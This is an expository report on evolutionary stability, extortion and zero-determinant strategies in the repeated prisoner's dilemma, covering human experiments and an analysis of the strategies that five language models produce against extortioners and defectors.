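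Errors also affect whether a strategy resists invasion. In *The Art of War*, Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) ran contests in populations of 100 with strong selection and flipped 5% of moves. Always cooperate replaced a robust generous ZD strategy 21 times as often as a neutral invader would have. Stewart and Plotkin's guarantee, proved for weak selection, does not hold under these conditions.

### Why no strategy resists every sequence of invaders

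An invader may differ from the resident only in situations that never arise. Among tit-for-tat players, always cooperate is such an invader. Nobody defects, so every player earns 3 points per round, payoffs tie in both ESS conditions, and selection doesn't stop always cooperate from spreading by chance.

A population in which everyone cooperates can still be invaded by defectors. If always cooperate has share a of the population and tit-for-tat has the rest, a defector in a long game averages 5a + (1 − a), or 1 + 4a, while the others average 3. Always defect can therefore invade only once a exceeds one half. The threshold is lower in shorter games, and with a stopping probability of 0.1 it falls to 44%.

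Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that some combination of invaders can undermine any pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. Tit-for-tat can lose ground even without a defector taking over. Suppose two rare strategies enter the population: a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, and tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-tat and the suspicious player take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the opening defection and averages 3 with the same player. It otherwise scores the same as tit-for-tat, so it gains ground.

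Boyd and Lorberbaum presented this as a challenge to Axelrod's argument that evolution would favour reciprocity. Their theorem left open whether some strategies might be safe in practice because only harmless variants could drift in. van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, defined that possibility precisely. An indirect invasion happens when a neutral invader makes it possible for another invader to have an advantage. A strategy is robust if none of its neutral invaders can do this.

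In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no strategy is robust in this sense if the game is likely enough to continue. García and van Veelen (2016) proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* that every equilibrium, meaning a strategy that is a best reply to itself, has a neutral invader that can give another strategy an advantage. Defection is vulnerable too, because suspicious tit-for-tat, which never cooperates first, can drift into a population of defectors. A player that opens with two cooperative moves can then establish lasting cooperation with suspicious tit-for-tat and invade.

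In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) simulated populations with no limit on how complex mutation could make strategies. The populations cycled between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies cannot escape the cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how players come up with new strategies than on how sophisticated those strategies are.

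### Mistakes, mutation and costs

The impossibility results rely on some situations never arising. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises eventually, and an invader that responds badly to one of them loses payoff. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that the original impossibility result may be a technicality that depends on players being too perfect.

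But mistakes don't protect every reciprocal strategy. In the simulations by Lee and colleagues, with 5% of moves flipped, always defect never took over a tit-for-tat population directly. Always cooperate took over 49 times as often as a neutral invader would, because it doesn't get caught in cycles of retaliation after an error. Without errors, it would have spread only by drift. Always defect then took over the always cooperate population 59 times as often as a neutral invader would.

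A steady supply of new strategies can also help sustain cooperation. If mutation keeps a share d of defectors in the population, tit-for-tat earns about d points per round more than always cooperate, because always cooperate gets nothing against defectors. Always cooperate is then no longer neutral relative to tit-for-tat and has trouble spreading. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) found that mutation promotes cooperation in the infinitely repeated game. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) found that it makes cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. An agent that occasionally meets a defector may therefore keep a useful habit of retaliation that it would lose if it met only cooperators.

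A payoff penalty for using a more complex strategy can also break ties. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that tit-for-tat has to keep track of the other player's last move, while always cooperate does not. Even a small penalty for this tracking gives always cooperate an advantage. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) finds that small penalties for complexity protect always defect from rare invaders, while the more cooperative equilibria remain open to indirect invasion.

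### Weaker standards and named invaders

Researchers have several standards to choose from if strict stability is too much to ask.

| Standard | What it requires | Which strategies meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary stability | Every rare invader does worse | No pure strategy, if players make no mistakes |
| Neutral stability | No rare invader does better | Infinitely many, with very different levels of cooperation |
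| Robustness against indirect invasions | No neutral invader opens the door to another | None, if the game is likely enough to continue |
| Evolutionary robustness | No single invader's fixation probability exceeds 1/N | Some generous strategies, under weak selection |
| Success over time | Populations spend more time near the strategy than chance predicts | Depends on payoffs, population size and mutation |

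Neutral stability is too weak to identify a good cooperative agent, since tit-for-tat and always defect both have it in long games. Evolutionary robustness is a stricter test, but it covers only one invader at a time, so it doesn't rule out invasion by a defector that arrives after a neutral variant has spread. Whether a strategy is robust also depends on population size. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, distinguish partners, which cooperate fully with their own copies and never let an opponent average more than R, from rivals, which never let an opponent finish ahead. In well-mixed populations, selection favoured cooperative strategies when the population and the benefit of cooperation were both large, and rivals, which include extortioners, when either was small. "Friendly rivals" are both partners and rivals,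 and they are evolutionarily robust at any population size. When players make errors, a friendly rival needs at least two rounds of memory, and only about one in 8,000 deterministic two-round strategies is a friendly rival.

A claim that an agent resists invasion therefore means little unless the tester specifies the invaders, their order of arrival, the payoffs, the population size and the error rate. Unconditional defectors and extortioners are obvious invaders to test. Unconditional cooperators are also worth including, although they exploit nobody, because a resident strategy that cannot keep them out may later be replaced by defectors.

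Fixed memory-one invaders may also be too easy a test. Lee and colleagues built a player that uses its first ten rounds against each opponent to estimate that opponent's strategy and check whether it is one of its own kind. The player cooperates with its own kind. Against others, it often cooperates while it is rare and defects once it is common. It took over populations of every memory-one strategy they tried more often than a neutral invader would, from about twice as often for win-stay lose-shift to 58 times as often for always cooperate. None of those strategies took over a population of these players.

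In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues estimated fixation probabilities for all pairs of 164 strategies. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their total payoff. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, sequences of moves that let them identify their own kind. An agent could therefore pass an invasion test by cooperating with its copies and defecting against everyone else, including strangers who would have cooperated.

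## Five language models' strategies put through both tests

Pal and colleagues' elicitation experiment covers every outcome of the previous round, so both tests can be run on models that have never met an extortioner or a committed defector. They avoided the game's usual vocabulary, told the models that the interaction lasts "several rounds", and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They chose settings that make the models' answers as consistent as possible. The table gives the strategies they inferred.

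| Model | Opening | After CC, CD, DC, DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | (1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | Win-stay lose-shift, loosely |
| GPT-4o | 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 1 | (1, 0, 0.54, 1) | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | (1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | Generous tit-for-tat |

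All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated right after being exploited. They differed most in what they did after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection.

For most of the models, cooperation depended on the prospect of more rounds. When the prompt described a single round, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected all 50 times and Gemini 42 times, while Llama cooperated all 50 times. But in live games of exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated, although a known last round presents the same choice as a one-round game.

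### Partners that are barely partners

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018), in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, sort most of the well-known strategies into partners, which are cooperative, and rivals, which never score lower than their opponent. If the expected number of rounds is finite, no strategy can be both, because a partner never defects first and a rival never cooperates first. In an endless game, tit-for-tat is both because the opening rounds don't affect the average payoff.

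Pal and colleagues found that in the endless game, all five models produced partner strategies, and that GPT-4o's, grim trigger, was also a rival. Every partner strategy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is a best reply to itself. When the game had a 0.01 chance of stopping after each round, and so lasted 100 rounds on average, only the strategies from GPT-4o and Llama were still equilibria.

Claude's strategy, Forgiver, fails by a very small margin. Against always defect, it cooperates every second round, so the defector's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1. In an endless game these average 3, the same as mutual cooperation. If the game can stop after any round, earlier rounds count for more because they are more likely to be played, and the defector earns 5 in the first. The defector's average becomes (6 − w)/(2 − w), where w is the probability of stopping after each round. This is 3.01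 at w = 0.01 and above 3 for any w above zero. GPT-5's strategy fails for the same reason. Gemini's fails because it sometimes opens with defection. Against Gemini's strategy, a copy of it averages 2.96, while Claude's more forgiving strategy averages 2.98.

Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, give two conditions that show how much room each strategy has. For the usual payoffs, a memory-one strategy that never defects first is a partner if

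- p(CD) + p(DD) < 1 − w/(1 − w), and
- p(DC) < 1.5 × [1 − p(CD)] − w/(1 − w).

The first condition makes it unprofitable for an opponent to always defect. The second makes it unprofitable to defect in the opening round and after mutual cooperation but cooperate otherwise. For Claude and GPT-5, p(CD) + p(DD) is exactly 1, so in the endless game they are on the boundary and would be only "mild" partners under the 2015 paper's definitions. The sum is 0.82 for Llama and 0 for grim trigger. Llama's strategy meets both conditions up to a stopping probability of about 0.11.

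Almost no randomly drawn memory-one strategy is a partner, mainly because a partner must cooperate with certainty after mutual cooperation. That rule is easy to arrive at, so it is less surprising than it may seem that five models each produced a partner. A model that cooperated at a rate of, say, 98% after mutual cooperation could also give fifty cooperative answers out of fifty, so that result doesn't establish certainty.

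### Changing the stopping probability, the payoffs and the memory

Theory predicts that players should become less tolerant as the game gets shorter. Pal and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt that gave the stopping probability as 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Claude produced Forgiver every time. At a stopping probability of 0.01, about 2% of a million randomly drawn opponents could earn more against Forgiver than a copy of Forgiver would. That share rose to half at 0.2 and to all of them at 0.5. GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after exploiting the other player, and Gemini became less willing to open with cooperation, but neither produced an equilibrium at any of the four values.

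Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger, or very nearly, as soon as the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, which made it a partner at all four values. GPT-4o's strategy was a partner at every value except 0.5. These two models did best by the theoretical standard, though Llama barely adjusted its strategy as the probability rose. GPT-4o's cooperation contrasts with an earlier result from Akata and colleagues, in which GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt gave a stopping probability.

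The next experiment changed the payoffs. Mutual cooperation earned 10 points, being exploited earned 0, exploiting earned 10 + x and mutual defection earned x, so defecting always gained a player x points. Claude again gave Forgiver for every x from 0 to 9. Always defect earns an average of 5 + x against Forgiver, so when x exceeds 5, Claude's strategy rewards defectors with more than the 10 points cooperators get. Gemini responded much more to x, opening with cooperation in all 50 trials at x = 3 but in only 5 at x = 9. Llama's response to being exploited was erratic, with cooperation in 43, 13, 30, 17 and 5 of 50 trials as x rose from 1 to 5. Only GPT-4o's strategy remained a partner at most values of x.

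The models also answered questions about every combination of the last two rounds, and the extra round had a large effect on invasion. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced partner strategies, while the strategies from Gemini and Llama were no longer equilibria.

Pal and colleagues ran tournaments among the inferred strategies from 15 treatments. Their main text reports that Claude's strategy won 12 of them, counting matches against copies of itself, and was always in the top three. But in their supplement's payoff tables, it is first or tied for first in seven and last in two (a stopping probability of 0.5 and x = 9). In the original treatment, nearly every match was continuous cooperation, so the scores were almost identical, with GPT-5's strategy at 14.9793 points and Claude's at 14.9792. Scores differed more when cooperation brought little gain. At x = 9, Gemini's suspicious strategy scored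 56.3 and Claude's 44.8. The tournaments included no extortioner or unconditional defector, so they don't show how the strategies would do against either.

### Against the extortioner

The remaining results are this report's own calculations from the published probabilities, not results that Pal and colleagues reported. The calculations assume long games without errors and treat each inferred strategy as exact.

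When two memory-one strategies play each other, the chance of each outcome in the next round depends only on the outcome of the last one, which makes the game a Markov chain. The table below gives the whole chain for the chi = 3 extortioner against Forgiver, the strategy elicited from Claude. Each pair lists the extortioner's move first, so DC in the table is CD from Forgiver's side.

| Last round | Extortioner cooperates | Forgiver cooperates | Next round |
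|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | 1 | CC 11/13, DC 2/13 |
| CD | 1/2 | 1 | CC 1/2, DC 1/2 |
| DC | 7/26 | 0 | CD 7/26, DD 19/26 |
| DD | 0 | 1 | DC 1 |

In the long run, the share of rounds with each outcome must stay the same from one round to the next. This gives three equations:

- f(CC) = (11/13) f(CC) + (1/2) f(CD), so f(CC) = (13/4) f(CD).
- f(CD) = (7/26) f(DC).
- f(DD) = (19/26) f(DC).

The four shares also add up to 1, which makes them 91/299 for CC, 28/299 for CD, 104/299 for DC and 76/299 for DD. The average payoffs are then

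- extortioner: (3 × 91 + 0 × 28 + 5 × 104 + 1 × 76)/299 = 869/299 = 2.91, and
- Forgiver: (3 × 91 + 5 × 28 + 0 × 104 + 1 × 76)/299 = 489/299 = 1.64.

Their gains above 1 are 570/299 and 190/299, the expected three-to-one ratio. The same method gives the other rows below. The table also includes the strategies always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift for comparison.

| Strategy | Extortioner's average | Strategy's own average |
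|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Forgiver) | 2.91 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.83 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5 | 2.76 | 1.59 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o (grim trigger) | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the agents by their own points would put always cooperate first and grim trigger last. Because the ratio is fixed, ranking them by how little the extortioner gained would reverse the order.

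An opponent gains nothing by extorting any of the five models' strategies. Against Claude's strategy, an opponent earns 3 points per round by cooperating and 2.91 by extorting, and the gap is larger against the other four. This holds for every extortion factor, because no opponent can average more than 3 points per round against a partner strategy. Against always cooperate, however, an opponent earns 0.73 points more by extorting than by cooperating.

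But being a partner does little for the victim once the extortion has started. Claude's strategy falls from 3 points to 1.64 and finishes 1.27 points behind the extortioner. In *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies foster cooperation* (2018), a Harvard news release, Martin Nowak said that a partner has to accept that the other player will sometimes get more, but makes sure that an exploiter scores less than it would by fully cooperating. That deters an opponent who wants points, but not one who wants to finish ahead or a script that never changes its strategy.

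In a large population, the lower payoff from extortion is enough to keep extortioners out. Players using Claude's strategy earn 3 from each other and 1.64 from extortioners, while extortioners earn 2.91 from them and 1 from each other. Claude's strategy therefore earns more than extortion against either opponent, so the extortioners' share of the population shrinks whatever its size. The same is true of the other partners in the table, except that grim trigger earns only as much against extortioners as they earn against each other.

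### Against defectors

Always defect is a simpler opponent than an extortioner, but some of the strategies that keep extortioners out cannot keep it out. Let c be the share of rounds in which a strategy cooperates with a defector. The only outcomes it ever sees are CD and DD, so

c = p(CD) × c + p(DD) × (1 − c), which gives c = p(DD)/[1 − p(CD) + p(DD)].

If a strategy cooperates in a fraction c of its rounds against a defector, the defector averages 1 + 4c per round and the strategy averages 1 − c. Forgiver has p(CD) = 0 and p(DD) = 1, so it cooperates in every other round. With c = 1/2, the defector earns 3 and Forgiver earns 0.5.

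| Model's strategy | Defector's average | Strategy's own average | Defectors spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 0.5 | From any share |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.5 | From any share |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.72 | 0.57 | Above about 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.18 | 0.70 | Above about 73% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | Never |

The last column assumes a large population in which everyone else uses the model's strategy. Claude's strategy fails the second ESS condition with the same payoffs as win-stay lose-shift. If defectors make up a share e of the population, they lead by e/2 points per round, so their lead grows as they become more common.

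Llama's strategy does better because it is less willing to cooperate after mutual defection. Its users score 0.28 points more than defectors do when the opponent is another user, and 0.43 less when the opponent is a defector. These differences cancel out when defectors make up 39% of the population, so a few defectors would die out, but a large group arriving together could take over. Against GPT-4o's grim trigger, defectors soon earn only 1 point per round, while users of that strategy earn 3 from each other.

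These results change sharply when the models are given two rounds of history. Against always defect, Claude's strategy then repeats a cycle of one cooperation and two defections. The defector's average drops to 2.33, and defectors spread only if they already make up more than two thirds of the population. GPT-5's figures are almost the same. Llama's result changes in the opposite direction. Its strategy stops cooperating after being exploited twice in a row but starts again after one round of mutual defection, so the defector earns 5, 5 and 1 and averages 3.67. That is more than Llama's copies earn from each other, and defectors can invade whatever their initial share of the population.

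When the models are shown one round of play, Claude's strategy lets defectors in and Llama's keeps a few of them out, but the results reverse when they are shown two. A deployed agent usually sees the whole record, so an invasion test based on one-round answers could rank these two models in the wrong order.

### When copies make mistakes

GPT-4o's grim trigger is the only one of the five strategies that always withstands both extortioners and defectors, because it never forgives a defection. Never forgiving does no harm as long as every move is carried out as intended. With noise, copies of a strategy sometimes defect against each other by accident, and how well they do then depends on how they return to cooperation.

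When one of two Forgiver players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they keep taking turns defecting until either makes another error. That error produces either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and Forgiver cooperates after both. Errors therefore start and stop these cycles equally often, so the two players spend half their time cooperating, for 3 points each per round, and half taking turns defecting, for an average of 2.5. Their overall average is 2.75.

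Tit-for-tat players fall into the same alternation, but the next error may lead to mutual defection instead of cooperation. They spend a quarter of the time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting, for an average of 2.25. Two grim trigger players defect for good after the first mistake, unless both err in the same round, so their average falls to 1. Win-stay lose-shift players both defect once after a mistake and then return to cooperation.

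| Strategy | Long-run average among copies, very rare errors | Average loss per player after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 2.1 points |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 3.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 13.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Forgiver) | 2.75 | Continues until another error |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | Continues until another error |
| GPT-4o (grim trigger) | 1 | Continues until both err at once |

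The strategies in the first four rows return to cooperation without a second mistake, so their averages approach 3 as errors become rarer. They differ in how long they take to recover. Gemini's copies often need several rounds to restart cooperation after mutual defection, because both must cooperate in the same round and each does so only 42% of the time.

Hilbe and colleagues point out in their 2018 review that win-stay lose-shift is the only memory-one strategy that keeps up mutual cooperation, answers every defection with at least one of its own, and returns to cooperating with a copy of itself after at most one round of mutual defection. Yet with the usual payoffs it lets defectors spread, as Forgiver does. A strategy can therefore pass one test and fail another. Claude's strategy makes extortion unprofitable but lets defectors spread, while GPT-4o's stops both, but its cooperation collapses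 after a single mistake.

Llama's and Gemini's one-round strategies do reasonably well on all three tests if the invaders are few. Neither model's two-round strategy does, because Llama's lets defectors in and copies of Gemini's defect permanently after one error, as copies of grim trigger do. Claude's two-round strategy keeps defectors out much better than its one-round strategy, but its copies recover less well from errors, averaging 2.21 points instead of 2.75 when errors are rare.

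Friendly rivals combine the strengths of partners and rivals. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) found them by exhaustive enumeration and singled out one that people can easily understand. They named it CAPRI after its five rules: cooperate, accept, punish, recover, and defect otherwise. "Accept" means taking the punishment after one's own mistake, and "recover" means returning to cooperation afterwards. CAPRI did well across a wide range of conditions in their simulations.

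## Whether people give in to extortion

In theory, an opponent who keeps adjusting its play to raise its own score ends up cooperating with an extortioner in every round. People can work out that cooperating raises their score, but they can also resent being extorted. Researchers at several laboratories have had students play against extortionate programs, or against each other, to find out whether self-interest or resentment affects their choices more.

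### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were the usual ones, and each point was worth 10 cents. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a computer.

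Two of the programs were extortioners that opened with defection. The strong one had chi = 3 and played (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), the version that suits short games. The mild one had chi = 1.5. The other two programs were generous ZD strategies with the same two chi values, and opened with cooperation. Against each of the four, a student could expect to earn the most by always cooperating.

| Program | Long-run average against a full cooperator | Average against the students |
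|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity | 3 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 2.37 |

The extortionate programs outscored every student they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs and in only 34.2% with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, and fewer than 14% always did.

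Students who faced the strong extortioner lost money by holding out. They earned an average of €7.65 from the game, but would have earned about €11 by cooperating fully. For every ten percentage points less that a student cooperated, the student lost 0.11 points per round and the program lost 0.29.

Hilbe and colleagues considered two explanations. The students may have had too little time to learn that cooperating earned them more, or they may have cared about fairness. The researchers favoured fairness because cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten, even though those programs were just as random and offered similar incentives. More than half of the students also said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

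However, plain reciprocity could explain much of the gap. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. A player who followed those two rates in a long game would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs. Such a player would only need to notice that the extortioner often defects, not that the split is unequal.

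A fixed rule doesn't explain how behaviour changed over time, though. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the games with the two strong programs. Students cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds with either program. By the last three, the rate was 85.4% with the generous program but 33.3% with the extortioner. Simulated learners reproduced this difference when they tried to narrow the gap between unequal payoffs and to raise the joint total when payoffs were close, but not when they sought only their own payoff. This is good evidence against pure payoff-seeking but weaker evidence for the alternative, since the comparison covered only two learning rules.

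### Telling people that the opponent is a program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found an apparently opposite result with the same two strong programs. They assigned 256 students in China to eight groups of 32 that differed in the opposing program, the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the experimenters told students they were playing a computer program.

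| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students not told | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| Students told | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long games with disclosure, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Students raised their cooperation with the extortioner from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Over the final 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The payoff relations imply that the students averaged about 1.65 points against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program.

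The two experiments don't really contradict each other. The short games without disclosure closely match the German design and gave the same result, so the difference in country can't explain the reversal. Extra time alone can't explain it either, because students who had not been told about the program cooperated less and less with the extortioner over 500 rounds. Time seems to help the extortioner only if the victim is looking for the most profitable reply.

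It is less clear why disclosure mattered. The experimenters told students that they would play "a fixed computer program", so students learned both that the opponent was a machine and that its strategy wouldn't change. People may feel they owe a machine no fairness and may expect none from it, and punishing an opponent whose strategy won't change is pointless. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the opponent was a machine, but they leave open whether a human opponent with a fixed strategy would have had the same effect. On Press and Dyson's account, knowing that the strategy was fixed would be enough, since refusal makes sense only if the extortioner might reconsider.

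In the 60-round games, students who knew they faced a computer still cooperated significantly more with the generous program. The difference disappeared only in the 500-round games, although McAvoy and colleagues write that it disappears once people know they face a computer.

### When people extort each other

Unlike a program, a person who tries extortion can become more cooperative when a partner defects in response. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, paired 102 students for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead. Without the bonus, players cooperated 55% of the time and some behaved much like generous ZD players. With it, cooperation fell to 35% and some players behaved like extortioners. Their partners often defected in response,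 but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. They earned less from the game itself than the generous players in the other pairs, and earned more only with the bonus included.

The label "extortioner" is loose here. Becks and Milinski looked for extortion among players who had already finished well ahead of their partners, and they acknowledge that the behaviour wasn't extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. The players' steadfastness still shows that punishment may fail against someone who is paid to win.

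Unequal power also encourages extortion. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one player in each group played separate games with two partners. In one version, that player could replace a partner with a waiting substitute every ten rounds. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power met the criteria for extortion, compared with one of the 17 without it. The 13 averaged 2.71 points per game and their partners 1.61, while both sides averaged 2.21 in the other 16 groups with replacement. A partner who resisted extortion risked sitting out the next ten rounds and earning nothing, which is far worse than mutual defection.

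D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, asked whether extortion succeeds when it can be part of an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing strategy. They used a trust game in which the first player does best by cooperating if the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The second player can therefore defect fairly often and still be worth trusting. Players met a new partner each round, and the first player saw either the partner's last move or how often the partner had cooperated so far.

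In theory, extortion can last only when the first player sees how often the second player defects. A first player who sees only the last move can't tell a partner who defects a quarter of the time from one who has started to defect more, and so can't hold the partner to any particular rate. The results were consistent with this. When players chose a move each round, 10 of the 29 second players whose frequency of defection was visible earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation, compared with none of the 27 whose last move alone was visible. When players submitted whole strategies in advance, the numbers were 17 and none, respectively. With frequencies visible, all the first players whose strategies could be identified tolerated some exploitation, and most commonly they required cooperation at least half the time.

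People may also give in when refusing puts their whole payoff at risk. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied groups that had to collect a target sum or face a 90% risk of losing all their remaining money. Some players gave less than their share, and in 73 of 135 games the others fully made up the difference. Milinski and colleagues speculate that people tolerate more extortion under this kind of risk. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player who refuses can still earn the payoff for mutual defection.

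### How refusal can change the extortioner

Miyagawa and colleagues prove that an adapting victim ends up cooperating with an extortioner. Their proof relies on the fact that the victim never lowers its long-run payoff by raising its chance of cooperating after any of the four outcomes. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) gives the full condition for Chen and Zinger's earlier proof as 2P < S + T < 2R, which the usual payoffs meet. In games that don't meet this condition, a victim may settle on some other strategy.

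The proof also assumes that the victim can tell which changes are profitable. In the German experiment, cooperating ten percentage points more often raised a player's score by about a tenth of a point per round. Scores in single rounds varied between 0 and 5, so a person had little chance of noticing that gain in sixty rounds.

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles and asked what happens if the victim's strategy is fixed and the extortioner adapts. They call a strategy unbending if an extortioner earns less against it the greedier it becomes. Generous ZD strategies are one example. An extortioner enforces x − 1 = chi(y − 1), where x is its own average and y the victim's. A generous player with a factor of 2 enforces y − 3 = 2(x − 3). Both equations must hold, so

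x = (4·chi − 1)/(2·chi − 1),

which falls from 3 towards 2 as chi rises from 1. The table compares this with the extortioner's average against other fixed strategies.

| Victim's strategy | chi = 1.5 | chi = 3 | chi = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.31 | 3.73 | 4.13 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.15 | 2.36 | 2.56 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous, factor 2 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.05 |

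Always defecting punishes the extortioner hardest but gives it no reason to lower chi, because the extortioner earns 1 point whatever it demands. The extortioner earns more by lowering chi against the generous strategy, but by raising it against win-stay lose-shift. Chen and Fu found that win-stay lose-shift is unbending only if T + S < 2P, which is false for the usual payoffs.

Against a chi = 3 extortioner, the generous player averages 1.40 points, about half a point less than it would by giving in. If the extortioner then becomes fair, both average 3, so one round of fair play makes up for about two rounds of holding out. Of the five language models' one-round strategies, only Llama 3.3 70B's is close to unbending. An extortioner using the smallest allowed divisor averages 2.89 against that strategy at chi = 1.5 and 2.78 at chi = 10.

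So whether the victim or the extortioner gives way depends largely on which of them adapts. Chen and Fu also modelled games in which both players adapt, at different speeds. Players who started out unbending could bring about fairness even when they adapted quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending. But like partner strategies, unbending strategies work only on an extortioner who wants points, unlike the players in the bonus experiment.

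### What carries over to language models

Anyone testing a language model against an extortioner has to decide what to tell the model about its opponent. The human results suggest that this choice could reverse the outcome. They also suggest that a test should separate two facts that Wang and colleagues disclosed together, that the opponent was a program and that its strategy was fixed. One prompt could describe a program that never changes its strategy, another a program that may change it, and a third a person.

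The number of rounds also matters. Sixty rounds were too few for extortion to beat generosity among people, even with disclosure, and many live experiments with models last only ten. Models may need fewer rounds, since they can read an exact record of every move and some may recognise the strategy. But a model that refuses to give in for ten rounds may not have found the profitable reply yet.

The idea of paying to punish is harder to apply to models. The students gave up money, whereas a model's points matter only as far as its prompt or training makes it pursue them. A model that defects against an extortioner may be punishing it or just copying the extortioner's last move. Matching each extortioner with a generous program, as Hilbe and colleagues did, gives a baseline but can't separate these explanations, because a reciprocator also cooperates less with the extortioner. The tester could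 learn more by changing what the model is told about the opponent. If the model refuses to cooperate only when told that the extortioner might change its strategy, it is probably bargaining. If it refuses just as often when told that the strategy is fixed, it is giving up points with no chance of recovering them, either from habit or because it objects to the split.

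## How language models answer opponents that exploit them

Students who faced an extortioner often defected in return, even when cooperating would have earned them more. It is less clear whether language models that cooperate with each other also retaliate in live play, where they can see the full record of moves.

A model can handle an exploiter badly in three ways. It can keep cooperating with a defector, cooperate in a round that both players know is the last, or never cooperate again after one defection. The table shows how many points each mistake loses in a ten-round game with the usual payoffs.

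| Mistake | Opponent | Model's points | Opponent's points | Model's points without the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in every round | Always defects | 0 | 50 | 9, by defecting from round two |
| Cooperates in the last round | Cooperates nine times, then defects | 27 | 32 | 28 |
| Never cooperates again after a defection | Suspicious tit-for-tat | 13 | 13 | 27, by overlooking the first defection |

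The model loses only 1 point from the last-round mistake. It loses 14 points from the permanent grudge, and its opponent loses 19. The model's cooperation rates in the three matches are 100%, 100% and 10%, so a tester who looked only at the rate could not tell the first mistake from the second.

### Early models

Language models from 2022 to 2024 ranged from always forgiving defection to never forgiving it. In the ten-round games in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, cooperated in every round with an opponent that always defected. Against the same opponent, Claude 2 defected in eight rounds and GPT-4 in nine.

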